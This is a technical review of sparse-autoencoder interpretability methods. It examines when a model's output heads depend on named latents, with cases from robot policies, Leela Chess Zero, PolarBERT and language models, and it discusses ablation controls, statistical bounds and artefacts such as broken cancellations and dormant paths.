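In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named latents after the robot's upcoming movements. They then clamped one latent at a time to a high value throughout each attempt and measured how the robot moved. On OpenVLA, clamping produced the named movement for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while clamping other latents to the same multiple of their maximum barely changed the movement.

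On π0.5, the same test moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping the latent named for movement in the +x direction reduced the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. When random latents were clamped, the share was 48%. Ahmed and colleagues found that the gradient of the action points against the directions that predict the movement, including those found by supervised probes. A small push along such a direction would therefore raise the probe's prediction of a movement while making that movement less likely. A test that recorded only whether each output changed would miss that they changed in opposite directions.

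These experiments establish effects on robot movement, but neither robot study compares two output heads.

### Chess: a policy head and a value head

Leela Chess Zero suits a direct comparison because its heads have clearly different functions. To find latents related to planning, Poupart trained an SAE on pairs of positions, one from a strong line of play and one from a weaker line. Poupart then examined the positions where each latent was most active, and identified one latent that seemed to track the protection of pieces and another that seemed to track threats involving rooks.

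The main evidence for these names is correlational. Poupart's analysis doesn't test whether removing the rook-threat latent changes the recommended move, the predicted result or the predicted number of moves left. The latents also contained little information about which line a position came from. A linear classifier using all of them reached an F1 score of 0.58, while random guessing would give about 0.5 if the two kinds of position were equally common.

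There is stronger causal evidence about Leela's policy head, though it doesn't involve SAE latents. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) builds on work by Jenner and colleagues that found signs of look-ahead in a transformer version of Leela. Jenner and colleagues replaced the representation of one square with its representation from a slightly altered board. Doing this to the destination square of a future move had an unusually large effect on the log-odds of the correct next move. Those log-odds come from the policy head, so the result doesn't show whether the same representations affect the value head, which predicts who will win.

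Sandmann and colleagues studied 8,648 puzzles where the policy head would have chosen the correct move given an earlier layer's output, but chose a different move given the final layer's output. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move chosen from the final layer.

The disagreement between the policy head and the value head doesn't show that they use different parts of the same representation, because they received different inputs. The policy head evaluated the original position, while the value head evaluated the positions after each of the two moves. The model computes a new representation for each of those later positions, with the move already made on the board.

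Sandmann and colleagues also steered the model away from concepts associated with safe play, which recovered the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles. This is causal evidence that such concepts influence the policy head. Measuring the value head's output on the same steered representations would show whether the value head also depends on these concepts.

SAE training can also favour one head before anyone runs a test. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the training loss for an SAE on a game-playing agent adds a term for predicting the agent's action scores to the standard loss:

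$$\alpha\|G(z) - \ell\|_2^2$$

Here $\ell$ holds the agent's scores for possible actions, $G$ is a linear map that predicts them from the latents, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. This term trains the SAE to keep information that helps predict actions. That makes sense for explaining the agent's choices, but it would bias a comparison between a policy head and a value head. No such term would preserve information that matters only to the value head, so the dictionary might omit it.

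### Protein and single-cell models

Biological models are natural candidates for comparing heads because they can have many outputs, such as a protein's sequence and its structure. However, two recent SAE studies in biology focused on other questions.

In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) examined a protein model with one output head. The head predicts the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, lose their folded shape. It averages the model's representations along the protein and applies a linear map. On 147 test proteins, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the measured temperatures.

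Murakami and colleagues trained a new linear model to predict the temperature from the SAE's 10,240 latents, then ranked the latents by their weights in that model. The DINOv2 calculation instead uses the weights of the head itself. The whole dataset has only 764 labelled proteins, so many different sets of weights could fit the data equally well, and the penalty on large weights determines which set the training finds. The ranking therefore shows which latents are useful for predicting temperature, but the model's own head may respond to different ones.

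The DINOv2 calculation would work for this model too, because both the averaging and the head are linear. Multiplying each latent's average value along the protein by its alignment with the head's weights would give its exact contribution to the predicted temperature. Murakami and colleagues instead used physical simulations to check whether some of the amino acids that their latents highlighted could plausibly stabilise the protein. They did not test whether the head depends on the latents.

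In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated latents in Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity. He zeroed up to 120 latents in each experiment, one at a time, and measured how latents in later layers changed across 200 cells. Between 65.5% and 89.4% of the strong effects were reductions, so the later latents usually depended on the removed one for some of their activity.

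These effects are all within the trunk, so they don't show whether any output changes. The experimenter could check this for each head by also recording its output during the same ablated runs.

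## Why would a head ignore information that its input contains?

Removing a latent sometimes leaves a head's output unchanged even though the latent tracks a property of the input. This has at least four possible explanations. The head may have too few outputs to respond to every direction of its input. Its prediction target may not depend on the property. Other latents may carry the same information. Or the trunk may have used the property in an earlier layer, leaving a trace that no longer affects the head. More than one of these can be true of the same latent, and removing that latent alone won't distinguish between them.

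### More directions than outputs

A linear head with $k$ outputs multiplies a representation of $d$ numbers by a matrix $W$ with $k$ rows. If $d$ is larger than $k$, at least $d - k$ perpendicular directions have no effect on any output. The weights split each decoder direction into two parts:

$$f_j = Pf_j + (I - P)f_j, \qquad Wf_j = WPf_j$$

Here $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the rows of $W$, so only $Pf_j$ can change the output. If $f_j$ points in a random direction and the rows are linearly independent, $Pf_j$ keeps on average a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $f_j$. With one output and 256 inputs, that is 0.4%. Geometry alone therefore makes weak effects common when a head has few outputs, but an effect is exactly zero only if the decoder direction is perpendicular to every row. A head with enough outputs need not ignore any direction. For example, a linear classifier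 with 1,000 classes could respond to every direction of a 768-number DINOv2 vector.

A nonlinear head has the same limit locally, because its Jacobian has only $k$ rows. PolarBERT's direction head returns a unit vector, which a small change can move in only two independent ways, so on any event at least 254 of the 256 input directions have no first-order effect. The uncertainty head's first layer maps 256 numbers to 128 units, so at least 128 directions never affect its output. Yet the uncertainty head is the one that depends on the bright-clean latent. The number of outputs explains why heads ignore most directions, but not which ones.

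Neuroscientists use the same geometry to explain how the brain prepares a movement without making it. They call a direction of neural activity *output-potent* if it affects the muscles and *output-null* if it doesn't. In *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014), Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues recorded from monkeys that could see a target but had to wait before reaching for it. Neurons in the motor cortex changed their activity during the wait while the muscles stayed largely quiet. Kaufman and colleagues found that these changes cancel out across the population. If a muscle's drive is the sum of two neurons' activity, for example, one can rise by 5 and the other fall by 5 without changing the drive. Before this study, the usual explanation was that the activity was a movement signal too weak to trigger a movement.

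In this example, the combined pattern has no effect, but silencing either neuron would change the muscle's drive. Similarly, two latents can push a head in opposite directions, so ablating both has no effect even though each is causal. Researchers who ablate a whole family of latents should therefore also ablate each one separately.

Later work gives the idea mixed support:

- Fakharian, Shoup and colleagues (2025), in *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*, tested it directly in marmosets. Spikes from each Purkinje cell, a type of neuron in the cerebellum, displaced the eyes along a particular vector, and the effects of two cells added together. Across the population, contributions perpendicular to the intended movement cancelled.
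- Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, argues that Kaufman and colleagues' model appears to contradict some earlier results.
- *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (2020) points out that different motor systems have different mechanisms. For rapid eye movements, a circuit in the brainstem acts as a switch that blocks the movement until it is time to make it.

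A switch differs from an output-null direction because the same activity affects the output once the switch opens. Similarly, saturation in a nonlinear head can make a latent affect the output on some inputs but not others.

Null directions are also easier to find in an artificial head than in a brain, because they can be computed directly from the head's weights. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024) had to estimate the movement dimensions by looking for activity that resembled that of the motor nuclei that drive licking. The closest biological equivalent to an artificial head is a brain-computer interface, where the experimenters choose how neural activity moves a cursor. Hennig and colleagues studied such an interface in *Constraints on neural redundancy* (2018) and found that eight of the ten dimensions they used to describe neural activity were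 output-null.

### The target may not depend on the property

A head has to ignore many directions in its input, and its training target helps determine which. A bright, clean event can come from any part of the sky, so brightness is little help in estimating where the neutrino came from, but much more help in predicting how far off that estimate is likely to be.

Even a direction estimate can depend on brightness. If neutrinos came more often from one part of the sky, the best guess would lean towards that part more for a dim event than for a bright one, whose own light is a better guide. The more evenly the true directions are spread, the less the best guess depends on brightness.

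Liao and Cao (2026) test the task explanation more cleanly in *The Objective Decides*. They trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with $R^2 = 1.00$. They then replaced the hidden layer's component along the probe's direction with its value from another state. This changed the prediction no more than a matched replacement along a random direction. They then froze the features and trained a new head to predict the pendulum's turning point, which depends on its energy. The same replacement now had 25 times the effect of a random one. The correlation between the change in output and the difference in energy between the two states was −0.01 for the original output and +0.97 for the new head.

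The second result is almost guaranteed, because a head trained to predict something equivalent to energy should respond to a direction that encodes energy so well. It is still useful because the features and the edit stayed the same, so only the readout can explain the difference. The contrast was weaker in some other systems. The correlation under the energy-related target was only 0.31 for an electrical circuit and 0.39 for an orbiting body.

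Liao and Cao also identify properties for which an edit will usually appear to have an effect for purely algebraic reasons. If a property is a weighted sum of the head's outputs, the direction that encodes it overlaps with the directions that produce those outputs. Replacing linear momentum, which is such a property, changed the next-state prediction with a correlation of −0.71. Because the output moved in the wrong direction, this is poor evidence that the network uses momentum as a physical quantity. The vertical component of a neutrino's direction would raise the same problem for PolarBERT's direction head, because it is one of the head's outputs.

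One could test the task explanation more fully by training several heads on the same frozen representation. If the explanation is right, heads with the same target but different starting weights should all ignore the latent, and heads whose target depends on the property should respond to it. If heads with the same target respond differently, the target alone can't explain the result. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues intervened on only one head per target, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the target from that of a particular training run.

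### The same information in several latents

A head may ignore one brightness latent because it responds to another. Removing the first latent then correctly shows that the head doesn't use that latent, but it doesn't show that the head ignores brightness. In a saturated head, a latent's effect may also appear only if one removes another latent too. This can't happen in a linear head, because the change in its raw output from removing a latent doesn't depend on the other latents.

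(Hennig and colleagues use "neural redundancy" for something else: different patterns of activity that produce the same output. That is the geometric explanation above.)

The natural test is to remove a family of latents together. Removing PolarBERT's clean family barely changed the direction error, but that family may not contain all the brightness information in the summary. The tenth principal component of the summaries separates the brightest fifth of events from the dimmest with an AUROC of 0.85. If a new probe could still recover brightness after the removal, the test would be incomplete.

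Redundancy is a bigger problem for properties that no single latent represents well. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues measured how closely each event's pulses follow a straight line, which could plausibly help determine direction. All the latents together predicted this property with $R^2 = 0.53$, but the best single latent reached only 0.12. It took 128 latents to reach 90% of the full score, although a better selection method might need fewer. Removing any one of these latents would reveal little about whether the direction head uses this property.

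Single-direction edits have the same weakness. Liao and Cao warn that such an edit leaves other copies of the information intact, so they call their positive results lower bounds. The warning matters at least as much for their null results, because the next-state prediction could depend on energy through a copy they didn't edit. The same doubt applies to the counter latent that Menon and colleagues found in a small language model. They held only that latent fixed, so the model could have tracked the count elsewhere.

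Removing some latents has no effect simply because they never activate when their concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes pairs of features that point in opposite directions, so an encoder that passes only positive values misses one of them. Removing the latent does nothing, but setting it to a negative value raises the missing feature in the SAE's reconstruction. These tests measured only the reconstruction, so they don't show whether a head would respond.

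### Use earlier in the trunk

The trunk may use a property to compute a prediction and still carry the property forward. PolarBERT's trunk, for instance, might use the auxiliary flags to give noisy pulses less weight when estimating direction. Once the estimate is in the summary, the head no longer needs the flags or information about how clean the event was.

The trunk appears to compute most of the direction estimate. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained linear probes to predict direction from the summary token after each block. The probes' error fell with depth and levelled off from block 6. After the final block it was 61.0°, only 2° worse than the nonlinear direction head. Changing brightness at the head's input therefore tests only the last small step and can't show whether the earlier computation used brightness.

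In Huang and Chang's counting model, a representation can lose its influence as it passes through the network. They took an image of a single rectangle and replaced the rectangle's activation with one from an image that also contained three squares. This raised the predicted count from 1 to 2 when done at layers 6 to 8. At layers 9 to 11 the prediction stayed at 1, even though probes can read the count accurately from object activations in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention has stopped moving the information into the summary token by then. The comparison with PolarBERT is imperfect, because the count information that remains in the object activations is not part of the head's input.

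PolarBERT's depth latents look like a direct test of earlier use.

| Layer of the summary token | Best depth latent (AUROC) | Lowest AUROC after matching | Change in direction error when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.984 | +0.006° |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.899 | −0.009° |
| 8 (the heads' input) | 0.598 | none passed | not tested |

The trunk may use depth despite the small effects at layers 2 and 3, because the experiment edited only the summary token and later blocks could still get depth from the pulses. A stronger test would remove depth information from every token, and remove it again in later blocks if it returned.

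It would also need to cover many layers, because a property can start to have an effect only in later layers. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied a language model's representation of its conversation partner's expertise, which the model has to infer because the dialogues never state it. Probes could decode expertise in early layers, but replacing the representation affected a late-layer readout only when done past the network's midpoint. A removal at layers 2 and 3 of PolarBERT could likewise be too early to show an effect.

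Brightness and cleanliness still need to be tested this way, because Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report early-layer removals only for depth. A simple version would change the auxiliary flags in the input while leaving the times, charges and sensor identities alone. If the predicted directions became much worse, the trunk would be using information that the direction head ignores by the end of the trunk. The edited events might not resemble real ones, so the test should also include a weaker edit or an intervention inside the trunk.

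The evidence so far favours the task explanation for the direction head's response to the bright-clean latent, but it doesn't rule out earlier use. Both explanations predict that editing the latent at the head's input will have little effect on direction, but only under the earlier-use explanation did the trunk need the property to estimate the direction.

### Why unused information stays in the representation

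It may seem odd that training leaves information in place when the head ignores it. The gradient explains why. During fine-tuning, the loss $L$ pushes the representation along

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = J^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial g}$$

If the head is insensitive to a direction $v$, then $Jv = 0$ and this push has no component along $v$. The loss therefore doesn't directly train the trunk to keep or remove the information along $v$. That information can still change as a side effect, because the trunk weights that affect useful directions usually affect others too. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021) describes a similar case in a model of the brain, where preparatory activity must be accurate in the directions that will affect movement but can vary freely in the others.

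In PolarBERT, some of the unused information comes from pretraining, where one of the two tasks was to predict an event's total charge from the summary token. A probe recovered total charge with $R^2 = 0.997$ before fine-tuning for direction and $R^2 = 0.960$ afterwards. Most of the information survived, but the unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.3% to 4%, which makes the probe's typical error nearly four times as large.

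Probes for depth and for distance from the detector's centre performed about equally well before and after fine-tuning. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can partly degrade unused directions. But total charge was also the property that lost its own training target, so its precision might have fallen even if the direction head used it. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint on a task that needs charge would help separate these explanations.

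Other evidence about what fine-tuning removes is limited. In *ViT-Split*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small DINOv2 model for segmentation and for object detection. Features in roughly the first six layers looked similar to the original model's. Features in later layers diverged, and the detection model focused more on corners and edges. They compared images of a single channel by eye, so the result suggests where features change but doesn't measure what information was lost.

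A network can also represent unneeded information without any pretraining. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, which found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Liao and Cao's pendulum network was trained only on next states, yet its hidden layer encoded energy almost perfectly. This may be because energy is easy to compute. A pendulum's state has just two numbers, and many nonlinear units can together approximate almost any smooth function of them.

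In Liao and Cao's 32-dimensional wave system, by contrast, a network trained to predict the next state encoded energy with an $R^2$ of only 0.13, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on an energy-related target. The simpler explanation here is that the next-state network hardly represented energy, although they list the wave among the systems where energy is decodable but has no effect on next-state prediction. Before asking why a head ignores a property, researchers should check that the exact network they are testing represents it.

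| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few outputs | Only the part of the decoder direction that overlaps with the head's weights or Jacobian has an effect | Edit the two parts separately |
| Target doesn't depend on the property | Other heads with the same target also ignore it, while heads whose target needs it respond | Train several heads on the frozen representation |
| Other latents carry the information | Removing all the carriers changes the output | Remove them together, then check with a new probe that the property is gone |
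| Trunk used the property earlier | Editing it in some earlier layer changes the output, but editing it at the head's input doesn't | Edit it in every token, layer by layer |

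## Which controls separate a real effect from an artefact?

All four explanations assume that the test result is correct. But an ablation can change a head's output for reasons unrelated to the concept the latent is named for. A test can also miss a real effect because the latent was inactive, the edit had the wrong sign or the statistical power was too low.

### The mistake behind each safeguard

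When researchers search 1,024 latents for one that matches a property, the best match may be due to luck. If no latent were related to the property and each were scored on 100 events with it and 100 without, a single latent's AUROC would typically fall within about 0.04 of 0.5, but the best of the 1,024 would reach about 0.63. Testing the chosen latent on new events removes this selection bias. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did this, the bright-clean latent's score fell only from 0.913 to 0.911, so luck played almost no part in its selection. The risk is greater when researchers rank latents by their effect on a head and then report those same effects.

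Matching on nuisance variables prevents a latent that tracks one property from being mistaken for one that tracks another. The meaning of a matched score depends on which variables were matched. The bright-clean latent's matched score of 0.79 comes from events with similar total charge, so it supports "clean" much more than "bright". The evidence for "bright" comes from the separate comparison of bright and dim events within the clean class. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured variables. Two of the five matching variables in this study are the angles of the true direction, which physicists know only in simulations.

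Editing matched control latents shows how much a head responds to any disturbance of its input. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues match firing rates, but two latents that fire equally often can move the representation by very different distances. Hoang and colleagues also match the latents' average strength. Matching the length of the edit, $|z_j|\,\|f_j\|$, would control more directly for how far the representation moves.

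Requiring a minimum effect size rules out effects too small to matter. If removing a latent changes individual errors by about 1.5° in either direction, the average change over a million events has a standard error of 0.0015°, so even a negligible shift of 0.005° would be statistically significant.

Predicting the sign in advance stops researchers from counting a change in the wrong direction as support. Getting the sign wrong can also hide a real effect. The code behind *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* did not at first account for latents that point in the opposite direction to the feature they match. Steering one of these the wrong way pushed the output below zero, where the model's last step clips it, so the measured effect was exactly 0 until a software test exposed the mistake.

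A positive control guards against treating a null result from an insensitive test as evidence of no effect. PolarBERT's brightness-support latent serves as one for the direction head, but its effect is more than 10°, so it shows only that the test can detect very large effects. A better check would apply edits that raise the error by known amounts, such as 0.1°, 1° and 5°, and find the smallest increase that the test detects.

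### What twenty controls can show

The simplest way to compare a latent with its controls is to rank them by effect. If the latent is no different from $N$ controls, the chance of it ranking at least this high is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with an effect at least as large}}{N + 1}$$

With 20 controls, $p$ can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the latent's effect is. If the test accepts changes in either direction, the minimum doubles to 0.095. Twenty controls may be enough for a few latents chosen beforehand, but not for a search through a dictionary, since about 49 of 1,024 ordinary latents would reach 1/21 by chance.

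Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues avoid this limit by using a z-score:

$$z = \frac{\text{effect} - \text{mean of the controls}}{\text{standard deviation of the controls}}$$

If control effects follow a normal distribution, only about 3% of ordinary latents will have a z-score above 2. But the control effects for the direction head are far from normally distributed, as the gaps between their medians and means show. The last column is calculated from the published z-scores, assuming they refer to the rise in error.

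| Latents removed | Change in direction error | Median control | Mean control | Rise needed for z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pair | +0.033° | 0.024° | 0.844° | 5.8° |
| Clean core | +0.018° | 0.033° | 2.966° | 12° |
| Clean family | −0.020° | 7.651° | 9.239° | 24° |
| Auxiliary latent | +0.004° | −0.006° | 0.247° | 2.5° |
| Auxiliary family | −0.008° | 0.025° | 1.305° | 4.8° |

The clean pair would have passed only if removing it raised the direction head's error by about 5.8°, over a hundred times the official minimum of 0.05°. If two of the twenty controls raised the error by about 8° each and the other eighteen by close to 0.02°, the results would match the published figures almost exactly. The researchers attribute the large means to a minority of control sets with dense latents, whose removal damages the reconstruction broadly.

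Even one such control makes the test much less sensitive. If one of 20 controls has effect $X$ and the rest have almost none, a latent needs an effect of about $0.49X$ to reach $z = 2$. With two such controls, it needs $0.7X$.

Switching to ranks doesn't solve the problem. If two of the 20 controls have effects of 8°, a latent with an effect of 1° gets $p = 3/21 = 0.14$. Adding more controls of the same kind doesn't help either, because about a tenth of them will still have larger effects than the latent. The controls have to be better matched to the latent. For this reason, the study's rules exclude latents that fire on more than 30% of events or are among the strongest tenth when active, though evidently some damaging sets remained. Researchers have to fix such exclusions in advance, because anyone who drops the controls with the largest effects after seeing the results can make almost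 any latent look causal.

The clean family's controls are even stranger, with a median of 7.7°. At least half of the sets therefore did serious damage, so a minority of dense sets can't be the whole explanation. Either the clean family has unusually little effect on the direction head, or matching firing rates isn't enough to make a fair control when 194 latents are removed at once. Even an effect as large as the support latent's 15° would have failed this test.

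The opposite mistake is to overstate the evidence from a control comparison. Hoang and colleagues report p-values as small as $10^{-15}$ from 20 sets of controls. They test whether the average control differs from the chosen latents, and the result becomes more significant with every control added. Suppose removing a control set leaves a model with 93.6% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and removing the chosen latents leaves 90%. With 20 control sets, this test gives a p-value of about 0.0004, although several of those sets would probably lower accuracy as much as the chosen latents do.

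### A null result needs a bound

The z-test could hardly have detected a change smaller than several degrees, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that a latent is inert. The small size of the measured changes, all below 0.05°, is better evidence, but a small average is convincing only if its margin of error is also small.

We can estimate that margin for the bright-clean latent. Clean events were 15.4 times as common among its highest activations as in the whole sample, so they make up at most 1/15.4 of all events, or about 1,300 of the 20,000 held out for interventions. If removing the latent changes individual errors by about 1.5° in either direction, the standard error of the average is at least $1.5/\sqrt{1300} \approx 0.04°$. The 95% interval around the measured 0.034° would then run from about −0.05° to 0.12°.

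On that assumption, the data rule out an average rise of 0.2° but not one slightly above the study's own minimum. "Inert" should therefore mean that the whole interval lies within a range researchers had agreed beforehand was too small to matter. They could calculate the interval exactly by resampling the held-out events. A separate interval for the change in the prediction itself would also cover turns that leave the average error unchanged.

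### Removing a latent that never fires

Any calculation of this kind assumes that the edit changed something. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests this assumption in a small model whose features are all known. The model represents 32 artificial features in 8 dimensions, 22 of them well. The author trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model and paired each of the 22 features with the latent whose decoder direction was closest. He then presented each feature on its own 500 times, removed the matching latent and measured the model's output.

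In a well-trained SAE with 4 latents active at a time, removing a latent typically moved the matching output 169 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. But 2 of the 22 latents (9%) never fired when their feature was present, although their directions matched it almost perfectly. In a deliberately degraded SAE with 13 active latents, 17 of 22 (77%) never fired.

The abstract describes the 77% as features that passed a 0.90 cosine threshold for recovery, but most of them can't have, because the degraded SAE recovered only about 11% of the features by that standard. The figure also depends heavily on the training run. When the author retrained both SAEs with stricter numerical settings, 18 features passed the threshold in the degraded SAE, and only 3 of their latents (17%) never fired. In the well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 again never fired, both because of the opposite-pointing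 pairs of features described earlier.

The author also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts that he defined with example sentences. Only 7 had a latent that passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those latents never fired. These numbers are too small to estimate how common the problem is in real models. The audit does support a quick check of how often a latent fires on the test inputs before removing it. If it never fires, removing it changes no head's output, so the experiment can't show whether any head depends on it.

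### An average effect can hide the effect on each input

A latent that is active, affects the output and has a larger effect than good controls may still not have the same effect each time. Hoang and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-2B using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. In one of their tasks, the prompt assigns labels to sets of arbitrary words, and the model has to give the label for the set it sees next. They found nine latents in one SAE that were active on at least 90% of examples.

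Removing all nine chosen latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Accuracy started at 100% because the test included only examples that the model had answered correctly. Removing control sets of the same size left accuracy at 93.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so the result for the chosen latents is about 19 standard deviations below the control average. In each of the other eleven combinations of task and SAE, removing the chosen latents also reduced accuracy more than removing the average control set did, with drops of between 4.3 and 82.1 points.

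They also removed latents one at a time, in up to 64 contexts each. They scaled each resulting change in the next-word scores to length 1 and calculated the average cosine $c$ between pairs of changes. If $c$ is 1, the latent always pushes the scores in the same direction. None of the nine latents had a $c$ close enough to 1 to count as having a single direction. Across all four tasks and three SAEs, only 3 of 239 selected latents did.

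Single directions were also rare among latents the researchers selected for their link to facts about cities and countries. Only 25 of 10,632 had one, although more had effects confined to a few directions. All these results come from one layer of one model, and many latents had no clear pattern.

The average of $n$ changes, each of length 1, has the squared length

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}$$

With 64 contexts and $c = 0$, the average is an eighth as long as each change. Measuring the typical size of the changes avoids this problem, but it doesn't show what removing the latent would do on the next input.

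It is easier to check whether an effect is consistent across events when the head has a single output, because the prediction can only rise or fall. Removing PolarBERT's bright-clean latent raised the predicted log error by 0.31 on average, which could mean similar rises on most events or large rises on a few. Reporting the share of events where the predicted error rose, along with the spread of the changes, would distinguish these cases.

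### Edits that activate a dormant path

An edit can also have a consistent, predictable effect through a path that the model never uses on real inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem in *subspace patching*, which replaces the part of a representation along a chosen direction with the same part from another input. Setting a latent's value is a similar edit.

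Suppose a representation $h$ always has the form $(x, 0, x)$, and a head computes $2h_2 + h_3$. On real inputs the output is $x$, and it comes entirely from the third number. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. If we patch an input with $x = 1$ by replacing its component along $(1, 1, 0)$ with the one from an input with $x = 5$, the representation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

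Changing one direction gives exactly the output for the other input, so the result looks perfect even though the third number is still 1. The chosen direction combines a number that tracks $x$ but has no effect on the output with a second number that can affect the output but doesn't vary with $x$. The first number determines how far the patch moves along the direction, and that movement activates the second.

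A second head that reads only $h_3$ would make the same predictions as the first on every real input, but the patch would not affect its output. The direction would therefore appear causal for the first head and inert for the second.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found directions of this kind in GPT-2 models, on one task about choosing the right name and another about recalling facts. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also include explanations that seem intuitive and desirable, and that the GPT-2 examples resulted from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions. The reply casts doubt on how often the problem occurs in practice, but the algebra in the example above still holds.

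For a head that takes the representation directly, we can test whether an edit works through a dormant path by splitting the decoder direction into the part that affects the head and the part that doesn't. If the representation hardly varies with the property along the part that affects the head on real inputs, the edit probably works through a dormant path.

The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because the search can find such a combination. The risk is lower for PolarBERT's named latents, because neither the SAE's training nor the choice of latents depended on how the latents affect a head.

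### Massive activations and broken cancellations

SAE latents can produce a related artefact without any such search. Language models often contain *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these values can concentrate 70% to 99.9% of a middle layer's variance in its first principal component (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*).

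An SAE can reconstruct this component with one latent that points along it, or with several latents that point partly to the side and whose sideways parts cancel. Suppose the component has size 100, and two latents, each with a value of 100, point 60° to either side of it. Together they add up to exactly the right vector. If we remove one, the other leaves a sideways part of about 87, in a direction where the original had nothing. If we remove both, no sideways part remains.

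Removing one latent therefore does damage largely by breaking the cancellation. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the sideways part of each of the 50 most damaging latents and keeping the main component. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

Such latents make up about 1% of the dictionary, but in the worst-affected models they dominate any ranking by ablation effect. They are also largely artefacts of a particular training run. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most damaging latents had no counterpart in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

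Ordinary matched controls may not catch an artefact caused by disrupting a cancellation. Replacing a control latent that isn't part of a cancellation will do much less damage, so the latent under test will look unusually important. Changing the replacement value helps in some models. When Delisle and Tan replaced active values with other active values instead of zero, 83% of the top latents in GPT-2 recurred across runs, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B.

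They propose two more general solutions. One removes the first principal component before training the SAE and adds it back afterwards. The other keeps the existing SAE but excludes latents whose decoder directions have a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with that component. With either solution, at least 73% of the top latents recurred in every affected model. The exclusion also made the ranking somewhat more useful for steering. On the task of switching the model's preference between "is" and "are", the success rate in Pythia-1.4B rose from 0% to 32%, though in Qwen-2.5-7B it rose only to 4%.

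The 0.01 cutoff wouldn't transfer directly to PolarBERT, because about 11% of random directions would exceed it by chance in 256 dimensions, compared with roughly 0.6% in GPT-2's 768.

Massive activations can also make an SAE look more accurate than it is. If the first principal component holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained share of the total. One set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained. A head may depend on this unexplained variance, so running each head on the unedited reconstruction is a better check than the variance explained.

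The problem was much smaller in the two Gemma 2 models that Delisle and Tan tested, where 87% and 92% of the top latents recurred. Broken cancellations are therefore less likely to explain the results of Hoang and colleagues, or those of Tiwari and colleagues on the truth probe.

PolarBERT still needs this check, but its main result doesn't look like a broken cancellation. If the latents in the clean family cancelled each other's sideways parts, removing the whole family should do less sideways damage than removing one latent. Instead, removing the family raised the predicted error far more than removing the bright-clean latent alone. This argument would fail only if the latents that cancel the bright-clean latent's sideways part were outside the family. The support latent's effect could more plausibly be a broken cancellation, since moving that latent in either direction harms the direction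 prediction, as breaking a cancellation would. However, similar latents appear in all four of the study's dictionaries, while most of the latents behind the artefact in GPT-2 don't recur.

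## Does the verdict depend on which autoencoder is used?

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Some of the unshared latents had very accurate descriptions, so an accurate description doesn't mean that a latent will reappear in another run.

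A verdict on one latent therefore applies only to the dictionary that contains it. To support a claim about the model, the verdict should also hold in other dictionaries trained on the same representation.

### Different latents in the same subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. With 64 latents active at a time, 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. SAEs trained with the standard sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. PolarBERT's type of SAE, which limits the number of active latents, was among the least stable.

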